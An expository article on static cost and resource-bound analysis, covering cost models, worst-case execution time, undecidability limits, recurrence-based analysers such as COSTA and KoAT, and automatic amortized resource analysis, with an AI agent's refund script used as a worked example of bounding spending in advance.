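# Static resource-bound and cost analysis: predicting the compute, time and spending of code before it runs

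## What it means to bound a program's cost before it runs

Static cost analysis is the branch of program analysis that works out, from a program's text alone, the most that any run of it could consume. The resource may be processor time, memory, energy, calls to an outside service, or money. Albert, in *Automatic Inference of Resource Consumption Bounds*, traces automatic work on the problem back to 1975, when Wegbreit built a system that handled a restricted class of functional programs. Aircraft and car makers now routinely use such tools to show that a control task will finish before its deadline. A newer use is for AI agents, which can write scripts that call paid services. Whoever pays the bill would like to know, before a script starts, the most it could spend.

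### Cost models and bounds

Before an analyser can bound a program's cost, someone has to choose a cost model, which is a table or rule that assigns each operation an amount of steps, seconds, calls or money. Dall'Olio (2026), in *CrossCheck I*, writes the model as a set of weights. Each kind of instruction *a* has a weight ω(*a*), and a run that executes the instructions *a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₖ costs ω(*a*₁) + ω(*a*₂) + … + ω(*a*ₖ). If every weight is 1, the sum is the number of steps. If each weight is the longest time the instruction can take on a given processor, the sum is an upper limit on running time. The same scheme can cover other resources, including money. *Inferring Parametric Energy Consumption Functions at Different Software Levels* (2015) explains that a resource in the analyser CiaoPP is a counter that the user defines, such as the number of bits an application sends over a socket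 or the number of times it reads a database.

The price of a single operation may itself be a formula. Providers of language models bill by the token, a short unit of text, and *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) gives the cost of one model call as

C = p_r·R + p_w·W + p_u·U + p_o·O

Here R is the number of input tokens already in the provider's cache, W the number of new input tokens written to it, U the number of input tokens that bypass it, and O the number of output tokens. Each *p* is the matching price per token. An analyser uses figures like these without checking them, as *An Approach to Static Performance Guarantees for Programs with Run-time Checks* (2018) states explicitly for CiaoPP. If the price list is out of date, the bound will be wrong even if the rest of the analysis is correct.

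An upper bound is a figure or formula that no run of the program can exceed. Since most programs accept inputs of many sizes, useful bounds tend to be parametric, meaning they are formulas in the input sizes. *Inferring Empirical Sound Resource Bounds via Symbolic Execution and Linear Programming* (Frontull, Meitinger and Moser, 2026) gives a small example. The program takes two lists of numbers and, for each number in the first, makes a copy of the second multiplied by that number. In the cost model, each element of the first list adds one "tick", and so does each multiplication. If the first list has three numbers and the second has four, the run takes three rounds of 1 + 4 = 5 ticks, for a total cost of 15. For lists of lengths M and L, the bound is M + ML. Programmers often write only O(ML), which gives the rate of growth but drops the constants, so it can't be compared with a budget.

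An analysis is sound if its upper bounds are never too low, given its stated assumptions (the literature on execution times also uses "safe"). A bound is tight if it lies close to the true worst case. A bound can be sound but too loose to be useful, as "less than a trillion dollars" would be for any script anyone is likely to write. *CrossCheck II* (Dall'Olio, 2026) describes a plugin that bounds costs inside Clang, a compiler for C and C++. Its bound for a merge sort of 256 elements is 3,148,271 cost units, which is sound but too loose to help anyone set a deadline. The plugin counts a reasonable 511 calls, but it applies the cost of the largest possible merge to every call, although most of them handle only a few elements.

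### Why testing errs low and analysis errs high

The standard picture of the problem comes from timing research. Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues, in *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem*, lay out all the possible execution times of a task along a line. The longest of them is the worst-case execution time, or WCET. A tester who runs the task on some inputs and notes the longest time will land at the WCET or below it. A sound analyser lands at the WCET or above it:

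longest measured time ≤ true worst case ≤ proved upper bound

Testing tends to underestimate a program's cost because the tester sees only some of the runs. The list program above takes at most 20 ticks on two lists of up to four numbers each, but 10,100 on two lists of a hundred each. A careful tester might guess that pattern, but rare branches are harder to predict. If no request fails during testing, for example, code that retries failed requests never runs. Wilhelm and colleagues point out that the worst-case input is generally unknown and hard to derive, and that most of industry nonetheless relied on measurement when they wrote.

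Static analysis errs high for a different reason. It has to cover every run at once, and it does so by discarding detail. Suppose, as Wilhelm and colleagues do, that a loop repeats 100 times, and that its body takes its full worst-case time on one pass and half as long on the other 99. The loop takes as long as 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5 worst-case passes. An analysis that keeps only the body's worst-case time counts 100, nearly twice as many. In practice the gap can be much smaller. Student case studies on industrial code, for processors without caches, mostly found bounds 5–15% above the measured times. Some of that gap may not be overestimation, because the measured times may have fallen short of the true worst case.

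Some methods mix the two approaches. Frontull and colleagues built a tool that explores every path through the list program for lists of up to four elements, then fits a formula that lies on or above every observed cost. The resulting formula, M + ML, happens to be exactly right for lists of any length. The guarantee covers only the lengths explored, so they call such bounds "empirically sound".

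### Bounds, forecasts and meters

People easily confuse the claims that a script will probably cost $4, that it cannot cost more than $9, and that it will stop at $10. Only the $9 figure is a proved bound, and a single run that cost $9.01 would refute it.

The $4 figure is a forecast, meaning a prediction of likely cost that a run may exceed. One test in *BAGEN* (2026) has a model estimate how many more tokens a half-finished search task will need. The model must give a low and a high figure, or answer "impossible" if it expects the task to overrun its limit. The instructions ask for the narrowest interval that covers the true number, but the true number can exceed the high figure. Forecasts are still useful because they are often closer than a bound to what a typical run costs, and they can be made for tasks that no analyser can bound.

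The $10 figure describes a meter, a counter that adds up cost while the program runs and can stop it. A meter works without any analysis of the program, but whether it can prevent overspending depends on when it receives the cost of each call. *Token Budgets* (2026) reports a trial of LiteLLM, a gateway between programs and model providers, with a limit of $0.0054. The gateway received the cost of each call only after the call had returned, so the call that crossed the limit went through, and the average overspend equalled the cost of that one call. A meter that estimates each call's cost beforehand and reserves the money can refuse the call. Even then, the script stops partway through its work, perhaps with half of the customers paid, whereas a bound is known before the script starts.

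### Why no analyser can bound every program

Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. Strachey (1965) gave a short proof. Suppose that a procedure T takes any program and returns "true" if the program halts and "false" if it runs forever. We can then write a program P that first computes T(P). If the result is "true", P enters an endless loop, and if it is "false", P stops. Either way the result is wrong, so T cannot exist.

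A general bounding procedure would give us T. Suppose B takes any program and returns a number of steps within which the program halts, if it halts at all. We could then find out whether a program Q halts by computing B(Q) and running Q for that many steps. If Q is still running after that, it will run for ever. This would solve the halting problem, so B cannot exist either. The argument holds even if B's bounds are a million times too high, so accepting loose bounds does not avoid the difficulty.

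No formula that a computer can evaluate will turn the length of a program into a safe limit on its steps, because the Busy Beaver numbers outgrow every such formula. The Busy Beaver number S(*n*) is the greatest number of steps that a Turing machine (a minimal model of a computer) with *n* states and two symbols can take before halting, when it starts on a blank tape. S(4) is 107. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proved that S(5) is 47,176,870 by settling whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. S(6) is greater than a tower of powers of two whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos.

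No procedure can always find a program's exact worst-case spending either, but an analyser can sometimes find an upper bound without determining whether the program halts. Suppose we add a $50 payment after the last line of a program Q that otherwise spends nothing. The payment goes out only if Q halts, so finding the exact spending requires determining whether Q halts, but $50 is a sound upper bound in either case. If Q instead pays one cent at every step, a limit on its spending is also a limit on its steps, so the analyser can't bound the spending without showing that Q halts.

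### Three ways of living with the limit

The proof rules out a procedure that bounds every program. Working analysers all promise less than that.

Designers can restrict the language. Programmers of hard real-time systems, where a missed deadline is a failure, avoid recursion or put an explicit limit on it, and they also limit loop iterations. The verifier in eBPF, a system for running small programs inside the Linux kernel, inspects a program's possible paths before the kernel loads it. It inspects at most one million instructions, counted across all paths, so a short program with many branches can exceed the limit. The Clang plugin that Dall'Olio describes is stricter and rejects at compile time any real-time function that allocates memory, throws exceptions, calls through pointers or contains a loop for which it finds no bound. These restrictions work well where one party can dictate how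 everyone else writes code.

An analyser may instead accept any program and sometimes answer "unknown". The general problem is undecidable, so the checks in *Interval-based Resource Usage Verification by Translation into Horn Clauses* (2018) return either a correct answer or "unknown". The documentation of Infer's *Cost* checker lists two common causes of unknown costs: recursion, which the checker does not handle, and costs that depend on an unmodelled library call. The second is important for agent scripts, which mostly call outside services.

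Analysers often return "unknown". Dall'Olio compared several on 553 C programs from the Termination and Complexity Competition. The plugin certified a bound for 147 of them. Two specialised analysers, KoAT2 and CoFloCo, bounded 288 and 264, so even the better of the two left nearly half of the programs without a bound. On 29 benchmark programs for timing analysis, the plugin bounded 142 of 220 loops without help. Anyone who uses such a tool to enforce a spending cap has to reject every program whose result is "unknown", including many harmless ones.

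The remaining way is to ask the programmer. Wilhelm and colleagues list the annotations that timing tools accept, including ranges for input values, limits on loops, and how often the program takes a given branch. In one of Dall'Olio's examples, a routine empties a hardware buffer, and the plugin cannot derive a limit for the loop from the code. The programmer supplies a limit of 16 passes from knowledge of the hardware. The resulting bound of 309 cost units depends on that number, and the plugin's report lists every such assumption as trusted. If an assumption is wrong, the analyser can prove a bound that is too low without giving any warning. According to Wilhelm and colleagues, most of the problems that came up in timing case studies had to do with setting correct loop bounds and similar annotations.

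### The refund script

Suppose that an online shop asks an AI agent to clear a queue of complaints, and the agent writes this script:

```
for each complaint in the first 200 of the queue:
    record   = try up to 3 times: lookup(complaint)
    decision = try up to 3 times: ask_model(complaint, record)
    if decision is "refund":
        try up to 3 times: pay(customer, amount)
```

The lookup buys the customer's order history from an outside service for $0.01. The model call uses at most 3,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens. A refund is at most $50. If any call fails three times, the script moves on to the next complaint.

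The loop is easy to bound because the number 200 appears in the script. No analysis of the script can predict the model's output, so a sound analyser has to assume that every complaint ends in a refund. Most of the other facts it needs are partly or wholly outside the script.

| What the analyser needs | Bears on | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest number of complaints | time, calls, spending | the script |
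| Attempts per call, including any that a client library adds on its own | time, calls, spending | the script and the library's settings |
| Longest time for one attempt, and any wait between attempts | time | timeouts, if the script or library sets them |
| Time for the script's own steps between calls | time | a timing model of the machine |
| Whether the services charge for failed attempts | spending | the providers' terms |
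| Token prices, and whether anything enforces the limits of 3,000 and 500 | spending | the price list and the request settings |
| Largest possible refund | spending | a check in the script, or a limit at the payment service |
| Whether a repeated request can pay the same refund twice | spending | the payment service's rules |

The last row is easy to overlook. A payment service may send a refund but lose the connection before confirming it. The script treats the call as failed and retries it. Whether the customer receives a second refund depends on how the service handles repeated requests, which can't be determined from the script alone.

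## Bounds from loop counts and recurrence equations

The oldest automatic method bounds a program's cost by counting how often each loop can repeat. Wegbreit's 1975 system worked in two phases, which Albert still uses to outline the subject. The first phase expresses the cost of each part of a program in terms of the cost of other parts, producing recurrence equations such as "handling *n* items costs 3 more than handling *n* − 1". The second phase solves these equations into a closed form, a formula in the input sizes alone, such as 3*n*. Albert complains that most later research concentrated on the first phase, although nobody can use the analysis without the second.

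COSTA and CiaoPP carry out both phases. COSTA analyses Java bytecode, the compiled form of Java programs. CiaoPP first translates a program into logical rules called Horn clauses, so one analyser can handle several languages.

### From a program to equations

Suppose a script starts *n* jobs at a remote service. Job *i* contains *i* items, and the script checks the job's status at most *i* times before moving on.

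```
i = n
while i > 0:
    status = start_job(i)               # costs q
    j = i
    while j > 0 and status != "done":
        status = check_job(i)           # costs p
        j = j - 1
    i = i - 1
```

*COSTA* (Albert, Arenas and colleagues, 2008) describes how an analyser turns code like this into a formula. The analyser starts with a control-flow graph, which has blocks of instructions that run in sequence and arrows that show when control passes between blocks. A loop appears as a cycle in the graph. COSTA moves each loop into its own graph, which makes the results for nested loops more accurate.

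Next, the analyser replaces data with sizes. COSTA represents an integer by its value, an array by its length, and a linked structure by the longest chain of references through it. It treats everything else as unknown. It then turns each instruction into a linear constraint, so `j = j - 1` becomes the constraint that the new *j* is one less than the old. COSTA doesn't track a size for the text in `status`, so it drops the test for "done" and allows for either result.

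It can now write the cost equations. B is the cost of the outer loop and C the cost of the inner one:

```
Total(n) = B(n)
B(i) = 0                        if i ≤ 0
B(i) = q + C(i) + B(i - 1)      if i > 0
C(j) = 0                        if j ≤ 0
C(j) = 0                        if j > 0    (the job is done)
C(j) = p + C(j - 1)             if j > 0    (the job is not done)
```

The last two equations apply under the same condition, so C(3) may be 0, *p*, 2*p* or 3*p*. Standard computer algebra systems are designed for recurrences with one value, so COSTA has its own solver, PUBS, which looks for a formula that gives an upper bound on all the possible values.

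### Ranking functions and the closed formula

To limit the number of passes, the solver needs a ranking function for each loop, which is a non-negative integer quantity that decreases on every pass. The inner loop can use *j*, which is positive whenever a pass begins and falls by one on each pass, so there are at most *j* passes and C(*j*) is at most *pj*. The outer loop can use *i*, which limits it to *n* passes by the same reasoning. Programs can find linear ranking functions automatically, because finding suitable coefficients for c₀ + c₁*i* + c₂*j* means solving linear inequalities.

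PUBS then asks what the most expensive pass of the outer loop could cost. A pass costs at most *q* + *pi*, and *i* never exceeds *n*, so the answer is *q* + *pn*. Multiplying by the number of passes gives

Total(*n*) ≤ *n*(*q* + *pn*) = *qn* + *pn*²

With ten jobs and a cost of 1 for every call, the bound is 110. The true worst case is 10 starts and 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 checks, or 65 calls in all. The bound is too high because the solver counts 10 checks for every pass, although only the first pass can make that many.

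A solver can get a tighter bound by adding up the cost of each pass. Pérez Carrasco (2021), in *Improvements to Parametric Cost Analysis and its Application to Smart Contracts*, proved a summation rule for one family of recurrences and added it to CiaoPP. For this example, the rule gives *qn* + *pn*(*n* + 1)/2, which is exactly 65. But using the rule requires knowing how the cost changes from pass to pass. PUBS needs only the highest cost, so its cruder method works on more programs.

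### A loop that waits for an outside event

Now suppose that the programmer wants the script to wait for each job however long it takes, and shortens the inner loop's condition:

```
    while status != "done":
```

The analyser can still draw the graph and write the equations, but the equations for the inner loop have lost their conditions:

```
C(j) = 0
C(j) = p + C(j - 1)
```

The analysis fails at the search for a ranking function. The value of *j* still falls on every pass, but the loop no longer stops when *j* reaches zero, so neither *j* nor any other quantity in the program limits the number of passes. Whether the loop ends depends on the remote service, and the analyser has only the script, so it returns no bound on the number of checks. Putting `j > 0` back restores the bound, but the script will then sometimes give up on a job that would have finished.

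Some of the altered script's resource use is still bounded, just as spending was when a single $50 payment followed a program that might never halt. The script starts at most *n* jobs, because if a wait never ends, the script starts no more jobs after that.

### Changing the cost table

Most of this work does not depend on what *q* and *p* stand for. If starting a job costs 5 cents and a status check costs 0.1 cents, the first script spends at most 5*n* + 0.1*n*² cents, or 60 cents for ten jobs. If *q* is 0 and *p* is 1, the same formula counts status checks. Researchers call this parametric cost analysis because the cost model is an input the user can replace. *A General Framework for Static Profiling of Parametric Resource Usage* (2016) extends the idea in CiaoPP with a framework that can set up equations for either the standard cost of a call or the cost accumulated in chosen parts of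 a program.

Albert, Arenas and colleagues, in *Termination and Cost Analysis with COSTA and its User Interfaces*, show three cost models at work:

| What the table counts | Program | COSTA's upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Bytecode instructions | a function that calls itself twice, on *n* − 1 and *n* − 2 | 18·2ⁿ − 13 |
| Bytes of memory allocated | copying a linked list | 12 for each further unit of list length, plus 12 |
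| Calls to `send` | a phone application that sends a text message on command | 1 |

*Removing Useless Variables in Cost Analysis of Java Bytecode* (Albert, Arenas and colleagues) suggests that whoever receives a program could reject it if its bound on billable events, such as text messages, is too high. Anyone checking an agent's script before it runs could use the same rule.

Swapping the table is enough only for resources whose use accumulates over a run. Peak memory is different because Java reclaims memory that a program no longer uses, so the peak can be much lower than the total allocated. To bound the peak, COSTA needs an extra analysis of which objects the program can no longer reach. For the list copy, this lowers the bound from 12 bytes per element to 8, although the bound's constant term is 24 bytes and the true figure is 8.

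### A new price list for Tezos

Pérez Carrasco's work on the blockchain Tezos gives an idea of how much effort a new cost table takes. Tezos charges for computation in a unit called gas, as Ethereum does, and each new version of its rules changes the way it counts gas. Pérez Carrasco wrote a translator from Michelson, the language of Tezos contracts, into Horn clauses, and took the price of each instruction from the platform's source code. In the version called Carthage, the formula was

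gas = (2 × allocations + steps + 100 × reads + 160 × writes + 10 × bytes read + 15 × bytes written) / 128

Individual instructions can have their own formulas. For example, adding two integers takes 102 steps plus a small number that grows with the logarithm of the larger integer.

The next version, Delphi, changed the prices but not the language. Pérez Carrasco wrote the new cost model in under a day, in about 500 lines, so supporting new prices takes little work, provided that someone copies them correctly. The following version, Edo, added new instructions, so the translator needed changes too.

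The thesis reports results for 25 contracts, each analysed in 0.2 to 1.1 seconds. CiaoPP found a finite gas bound for every operation in 22 of them. In the other three, at least one operation had an infinite bound. For 11 of the 25 contracts, CiaoPP found no safe bound on how much the stored data could grow. Because Pérez Carrasco selected the contracts to show a range of features, the figures are weak evidence of how often CiaoPP would succeed on contracts in general.

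### Why bounds go missing or come out too high

Many failures come from the analyser replacing data with sizes. One of COSTA's test programs takes a list of numbers and computes the factorial of each. COSTA measures the list by its length, which limits the number of factorials, but the time each one takes depends on the number stored in the list. COSTA proves that the program halts but reports that it could not find an upper bound. A script that reads a page count from a service's reply and then fetches that many pages would cause the same problem. Adding a check that the count is at most 50 gives the analyser a number it can use in a bound.

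The choice of size measure can also hide information that the program contains. In the first translation of Tezos contracts, a contract's inputs arrived packed inside a list that always had one element. Measured by length, this list had size 1 whatever the inputs were, so CiaoPP could not express a cost in terms of them. Pérez Carrasco solved this by unpacking the inputs into separate arguments.

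When COSTA cannot see the code of a library method, it can leave the method's cost as a symbol. Its first bound for the list copy contains *k*₁, *k*₂ and *k*₃ for three library methods, and when Albert and colleagues had COSTA analyse the library as well, all three were zero. The Tezos tool is stricter. One smart contract applies a function supplied by the caller to every element of a list, and the cost model makes the function's cost infinite because the function could be anything. A symbol is more useful to someone who can fill in the price later, for example from a contract with the service being called.

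Assuming the worst case for every call can also inflate a bound badly. Suppose a script adds one message to a buffer on each of 200 passes and occasionally sends everything in the buffer. It can send only 200 messages in all. But it may send up to 200 at once, and a solver that multiplies this by 200 passes gets a bound of 40,000. Automatic amortized resource analysis avoids the problem by counting the send for each message in advance, when the script adds the message to the buffer.

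### Harder loops and recent results

Some simple loops have no linear ranking function. One such loop runs while *x* is positive, and on each pass adds *y* to *x* and then lowers *y* by one. If *x* starts at 1 and *y* at 10, *x* climbs to 56 before it starts to fall, and the loop ends after 22 passes. KoAT, an analyser for programs on integers, can handle this loop with a sequence of functions, since *y* falls first and *x* falls once *y* is negative. Lommen, Meyer and Giesl (2026) explain in *KoAT* that if all the functions in such a sequence are linear, the number of passes is at most linear in the starting values.

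Loops that multiply variables together are harder to bound, because automatic methods for finding ranking functions are essentially limited to linear arithmetic. For some of these loops, KoAT instead derives a formula for each variable's value after *k* passes. This requires that there be no circular dependencies between variables and that no variable is, for example, squared in its own update. Only 26 of 1,511 loops from a standard benchmark collection broke the first condition.

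KoAT also alternates between bounding loops and bounding the values they produce, since one loop's result may set the length of the next. *Modular Automatic Complexity Analysis of Recursive Integer Programs* (Lommen and Giesl, 2025) extends this to recursive functions. Its example adds up the factorials from 1 to *x* and then runs a second loop whose length grows with the logarithm of the sum. KoAT's bound on the sum is *x* · *x*ˣ when the sum starts at zero. For *x* = 5 that is 15,625, while the true sum is 153. The logarithm shrinks the error so much that the second loop still takes fewer steps than the first, and KoAT correctly reports quadratic growth for the whole program. An earlier version ignored the results of function calls and found no bound.

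Lommen and colleagues tested KoAT on 838 programs from the collection used in the annual Termination and Complexity Competition, with a limit of one minute for each:

| Analyser | Programs with a finite bound, out of 838 |
|---|---|
| KoAT (2026) | 548 |
| KoAT, original version | 475 |
| CoFloCo | 457 |

KoAT found bounds for 548 programs, or 65%, and 402 of those bounds were linear or better. 100% is not a reasonable expectation, since some programs may have no finite bound. In a separate set of 1,222 programs, another tool proved that 522 can run forever. The test programs are also simpler than ordinary software. KoAT accepts only integer variables, and it can translate C programs into that form only if they use no pointers.

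The comparison covers only rates of growth, but an example from Lommen and colleagues shows why the exact formulas need checking too. On each pass, a loop doubles *x* and triples a second number, which starts at 1, until the second number catches up with *x*. They state that the loop makes at most log₂(*x*) + 2 passes, where *x* is the starting value. The growth is logarithmic, but for *x* = 8 their formula allows five passes and the loop makes six. The correct limit is the logarithm of *x* to base 1.5, rounded up.

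## Automatic amortized resource analysis

Amortized analysis avoids overestimates like the one for the message buffer by bounding the total resource use of a sequence of operations. It counts operations that use few resources as using slightly more than they do, and the surplus covers the occasional operation that uses many. Automatic amortized resource analysis (AARA) tracks this surplus in a program's types, so a computer can find the bound by solving linear inequalities.

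### The potential method

Functional programs often build a queue out of two lists, because a program can add or remove an element quickly only at the head of a list. New elements go onto the back list, and removals take elements from the front list. When the front list is empty, the next removal reverses the back list and makes it the new front. Suppose an analysis counts only the elements moved during reversals. If a program adds 100 elements to an empty queue and then removes them all, the first removal moves 100 elements and the other 99 move none. Multiplying the worst case for one removal by the number of removals gives 10,000, which is a hundred times the actual total.

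Robert Tarjan described a way to get the right answer in 1985. The potential method assigns every state of a data structure a non-negative number, its potential, which stands for cost that earlier operations have already paid. The analyst also picks an amortized cost for each operation and proves that

true cost + potential afterwards ≤ potential before + amortized cost

When we add these inequalities over a sequence of operations, the intermediate potentials cancel, so the total actual cost is at most the starting potential plus the sum of the amortized costs.

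*Potential Functions as Types* (Grodin, Chu et al., 2026) analyses the queue by setting its potential to the length of the back list. Adding an element has a true cost of 0 but raises the potential by 1, so its amortized cost is 1. A removal that reverses *k* elements has a true cost of *k*, but the potential falls from *k* to 0, so its amortized cost is 0. If the queue starts empty, 100 additions and any number of removals therefore have a total cost of at most 100. We can also picture the potential as one credit on each element of the back list, which a reversal spends when it moves that element.

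The argument fails if a program can reuse an old queue. In a functional language, removing an element returns a new queue and leaves the old one intact, so a program can take a queue with 100 elements in its back list and remove the first element from that same version twice. Each removal reverses the back list, so together they need 200 credits, but the queue held only 100. An automatic method has to make sure that no credit is used twice.

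### Credit in types

Martin Hofmann came to the problem through memory. In a language that he described in 2000, a program receives free memory cells as part of its input, and building a list uses them up. The cells have an affine type, which means that the program can use each one at most once. Hofmann asked Steffen Jost, then a student, whether a tool could add these cells to ordinary programs automatically. Jost replaced the cells with numbers attached to types, and in 2003 the two published the result as a way to bound memory use. Hoffmann and Jost (2022), in *Two decades of automatic amortized resource analysis*, tell this history and survey the dozens of papers that followed. (The first author is Jan Hoffmann, not Martin Hofmann.)

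In AARA, a list type specifies how many credits each element carries. Each element of a list of type L(*p*) carries *p* credits, so a list of *n* elements has a potential of *pn*, and an empty list has none. Adding an element to an L(*p*) list uses up *p* credits, plus any that the operation itself requires under the cost model. Splitting a non-empty L(*p*) list into its first element and the rest releases *p* credits, and the rest still has type L(*p*).

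If a program uses a list in two places, the type system splits the list's credits between the two uses. An L(3) list can serve as an L(2) list in one place and an L(1) list in the other, but not as an L(3) list in both. The type system allows credits to go unused but not to be copied. Credits exist only in the analysis, so the compiled program contains no counter for them.

The amounts need not be whole numbers. A function that adds up a list in pairs and uses one credit per pair needs half a credit per element. According to Hoffmann and Jost, this displeased Hofmann, who wanted each credit to stand for a real memory cell, which cannot be divided. Hofmann and Jost then proved that they could always turn a fractional solution into a whole-number one.

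### Inferring a bound for append

The function `append` joins two lists by copying the first one onto the front of the second:

```
append(x, y) =
    if x is empty: return y
    otherwise:     split x into its first element h and the rest t
                   z = append(t, y)
                   return z with h added at the front
```

Suppose that each new list cell costs 1. The analyser starts by giving every type an unknown amount of credit. The argument *x* has type L(*p*), *y* has type L(*r*), and the result has type L(*s*). The function may also need *q* loose credits at the start and have *q*′ left at the end. The analyser then goes through the code and writes down what each step requires:

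| Step | Credits available | Credits needed | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* is empty, return *y* | *q* loose, *r* per element of *y* | *q*′ loose, *s* per element of the result | *q* ≥ *q*′ and *r* ≥ *s* |
| Call `append(t, y)` | *q* + *p*, since splitting *x* releases *p* | *q* | *q* + *p* ≥ *q* |
| Add *h* to *z* | *p* + *q*′, after the call has returned *q*′ | 1 for the cell, *s* for the new element, *q*′ to return | *p* ≥ 1 + *s* |

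All the constraints are linear, so a standard linear-programming solver can find the smallest amounts that satisfy them. If the result needs no credit, *s* is 0, and the solver sets *p* to 1 and everything else to 0. Each element of *x* then carries one credit and *y* carries none, so the bound is the length of *x*, |*x*|. This bound is exact because `append` makes one new cell for each element of *x*.

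The analyser did not need a separate ranking function or a recurrence solver. It assumed that the recursive call has the same type as the function itself. The soundness proof justifies this apparently circular assumption by induction, since the recursive call is a shorter part of the same run.

Inference fails when no amount of credit is enough. For example, the loop that waits for a remote job can be written as a function that checks the job once and calls itself if the job isn't done. If each check uses 1 credit, the function starts with *q* credits, uses 1, and must still have *q* for the next call. This requires *q* ≥ 1 + *q*, which has no solution, so the analyser reports no bound. If the function also takes a list with one element for each permitted attempt, and removes an element before each check, the credits on that list can cover the checks.

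### Joining three lists

The constraints for `append` have more than one solution. For any *s*, the function can take an L(1 + *s*) list and an L(*s*) list and return an L(*s*) list. A later operation can use the *s* credits left on each element of the result.

If the result of `append(append(x, y), z)` needs no credit, the outer call needs one credit on each element of its first argument, which is the result of the inner call. The inner call must therefore return an L(1) list, so for that call *s* is 1, *x* has type L(2), and *y* has type L(1). The bound is 2|*x*| + |*y*|. Each element of *x* needs two credits because both calls copy it. If *x*, *y* and *z* have 3, 4 and 5 elements, the inner call makes 3 cells and the outer call makes 7, which matches the bound of 2 × 3 + 4 = 10.

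The same method gives |*x*| + |*y*| for `append(x, append(y, z))`, or 7 cells for these lists. A programmer who compares the two bounds can see that the second version produces the same result using fewer cells.

Here `append` has a different type in each call, so analysers copy the function's constraints at every call and give each copy fresh unknowns. The number of constraints can therefore grow exponentially with the depth of calls, although Hoffmann and Jost report that this has mostly not been a problem in practice.

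### What the soundness theorem guarantees

Suppose that a program has an AARA type with *q* loose credits at the start and *q*′ at the end, and that a run of it finishes with a result. Writing Φ for the potential that the types assign to data, the theorem guarantees that

cost of the run + Φ(result) + *q*′ ≤ Φ(inputs) + *q*

The credits available at the start cover all the resources used and any credits left at the end. For `append`, the inputs carry (1 + *s*)|*x*| + *s*|*y*| credits and the result carries *s*(|*x*| + |*y*|). The difference is |*x*| for any *s*.

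If a program can give back a resource, such as memory, the starting credits also cover its peak use. Hoffmann and Jost describe a variant of the proof for runs that crash or never end, so an AARA bound doesn't depend on the program halting. The same was true of the $50 bound on the single payment in the first section.

One proof can cover every resource measure that assigns each instruction a fixed amount. To bound running time, researchers combined AARA with a low-level analysis that assigns a time to each short stretch of compiled code. On a simple processor, the Renesas M32C/85, the resulting bounds were less than 34% above the longest measured times.

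Small changes to the rules give other kinds of result. For example, if every credit must be used, the analysis gives exact resource usage. Hoffmann and Jost see a use for exact results in security, because a program whose running time varies with a password could leak the password.

### Polynomial bounds

A fixed credit per element gives only linear bounds, but many programs compare every element with every other. Jan Hoffmann and Martin Hofmann extended AARA to such programs in 2010 by attaching credit to pairs of elements. A list of *n* elements has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, a number that mathematicians call the binomial coefficient "*n* choose 2". We can write L(*a*, *b*) for a list with *a* credits on each element and *b* on each pair, so that its potential is

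*an* + *b* · *n*(*n* − 1)/2

When a program removes the first element, the pairs containing it disappear, and each pair's *b* credits move to its other element. The rest of the list therefore has type L(*a* + *b*, *b*), and the removal releases *a* credits as before. The new amounts are sums of the old ones, so the constraints are still linear even though the bound is quadratic. Credits on groups of three or more elements give bounds of higher degree in the same way.

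Insertion sort, for example, removes the first element of a list, sorts the rest, and inserts the element into the result. Inserting into a sorted list of *m* elements takes at most *m* comparisons, so the sorted list needs one credit per element. If the input has type L(0, 1), removing the first element leaves a list of type L(1, 1). The recursive call uses the credits on pairs, and the credit on each element passes through to the sorted list, where the insertion uses it. The bound is *n*(*n* − 1)/2. For four elements this is 6, which matches the worst case of 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 comparisons.

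The analyser must separately prove that credits "pass through" the recursive call. It types the sorting function a second time, with every operation using no credits, and shows that a list that goes in with one credit per element comes out with one credit per element. Researchers call the resulting type a cost-free type.

Some bounds depend on the product of two lists' sizes. If a program sorts `append(x, y)`, where the lists have *n* and *m* elements, the bound can include an *nm* term for the pairs with one element from each list. Credits assigned to each list separately can't express this term. A 2011 extension adds products of sizes, which also lets the analysis handle more combinations of functions.

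Exponential bounds suit programs that call themselves twice at every step. They use Stirling numbers of the second kind in place of binomial coefficients. These numbers count the ways to divide a set into a given number of groups, and include formulas such as 2ⁿ − 1. They follow a rule similar to that of binomial coefficients when a list loses an element, so linear programming still works. Logarithmic bounds are harder because removing an element from a list with potential log *n* releases a small amount of credit that no simple annotation on the rest of the list can represent. One proposal uses potentials of the form log(*an* + *b*), but finding *a* and *b* requires solving nonlinear constraints.

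### Resource Aware ML, exceptions and effects

Resource Aware ML (RaML) implements AARA for functional programs and infers polynomial bounds, including products of input sizes. It accepts programs that raise exceptions, since stopping early can only lower the cost. Until recently, neither RaML nor any other AARA tool could analyse a program that catches an exception and carries on. Such programs are common; the retries in the refund script, for instance, would normally use exception handlers.

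*Handling Exceptions and Effects with Automatic Resource Analysis* (Chu, Guo and Hoffmann, 2026) closes this gap with a tool called RaML+. In its main example, a function computes the squared distance between two vectors, stored as lists of coordinates, and raises an exception if the second vector is shorter than the first. Another function applies this one to many vectors and catches the exception at a cost of 1. The bound doesn't need an extra 1 per vector for the handler, because the exception occurs only if the first vector still has an unprocessed coordinate, and the credit on that coordinate can cover the handler's cost. RaML+ uses this credit by setting how much each exception must carry to its handler.

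The results below count function calls and handler runs, for *v* vectors with *c* coordinates in total or a list of *n* numbers:

| Program | RaML | RaML+ |
|---|---|---|
| Distances, without a handler | 1 + 3*v* + *c*, in 0.07 s | 1 + 3*v* + *c*, in 0.02 s |
| Distances, with a handler | no bound | 1 + 3*v* + *c*, in 0.03 s |
| Nearest vectors to a point | no bound | 1 + 3*v* + *c*, in 0.12 s |
| Check that a list is in order and quicksort it if not | no bound | *n* + *n*(*n* − 1)/2, in 0.07 s |

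RaML+ also supports effects, which generalise exceptions by letting the program resume from the point where it stopped. For example, a program might pass a value to its handler to be stored and then continue. RaML+ requires the handler to resume the program at most once, because a second resumption could use the same credits again.

One test for effects stores lists in the two-list queue described above. For *v* lists with *c* elements in total, RaML+ found a bound of 8 + 13*v* + *c*. When Chu and colleagues replaced the queue with a single list that the program must walk to the end of, RaML+ found no bound. Each request's resource use then depends on how much the list already holds, which the request's type cannot express.

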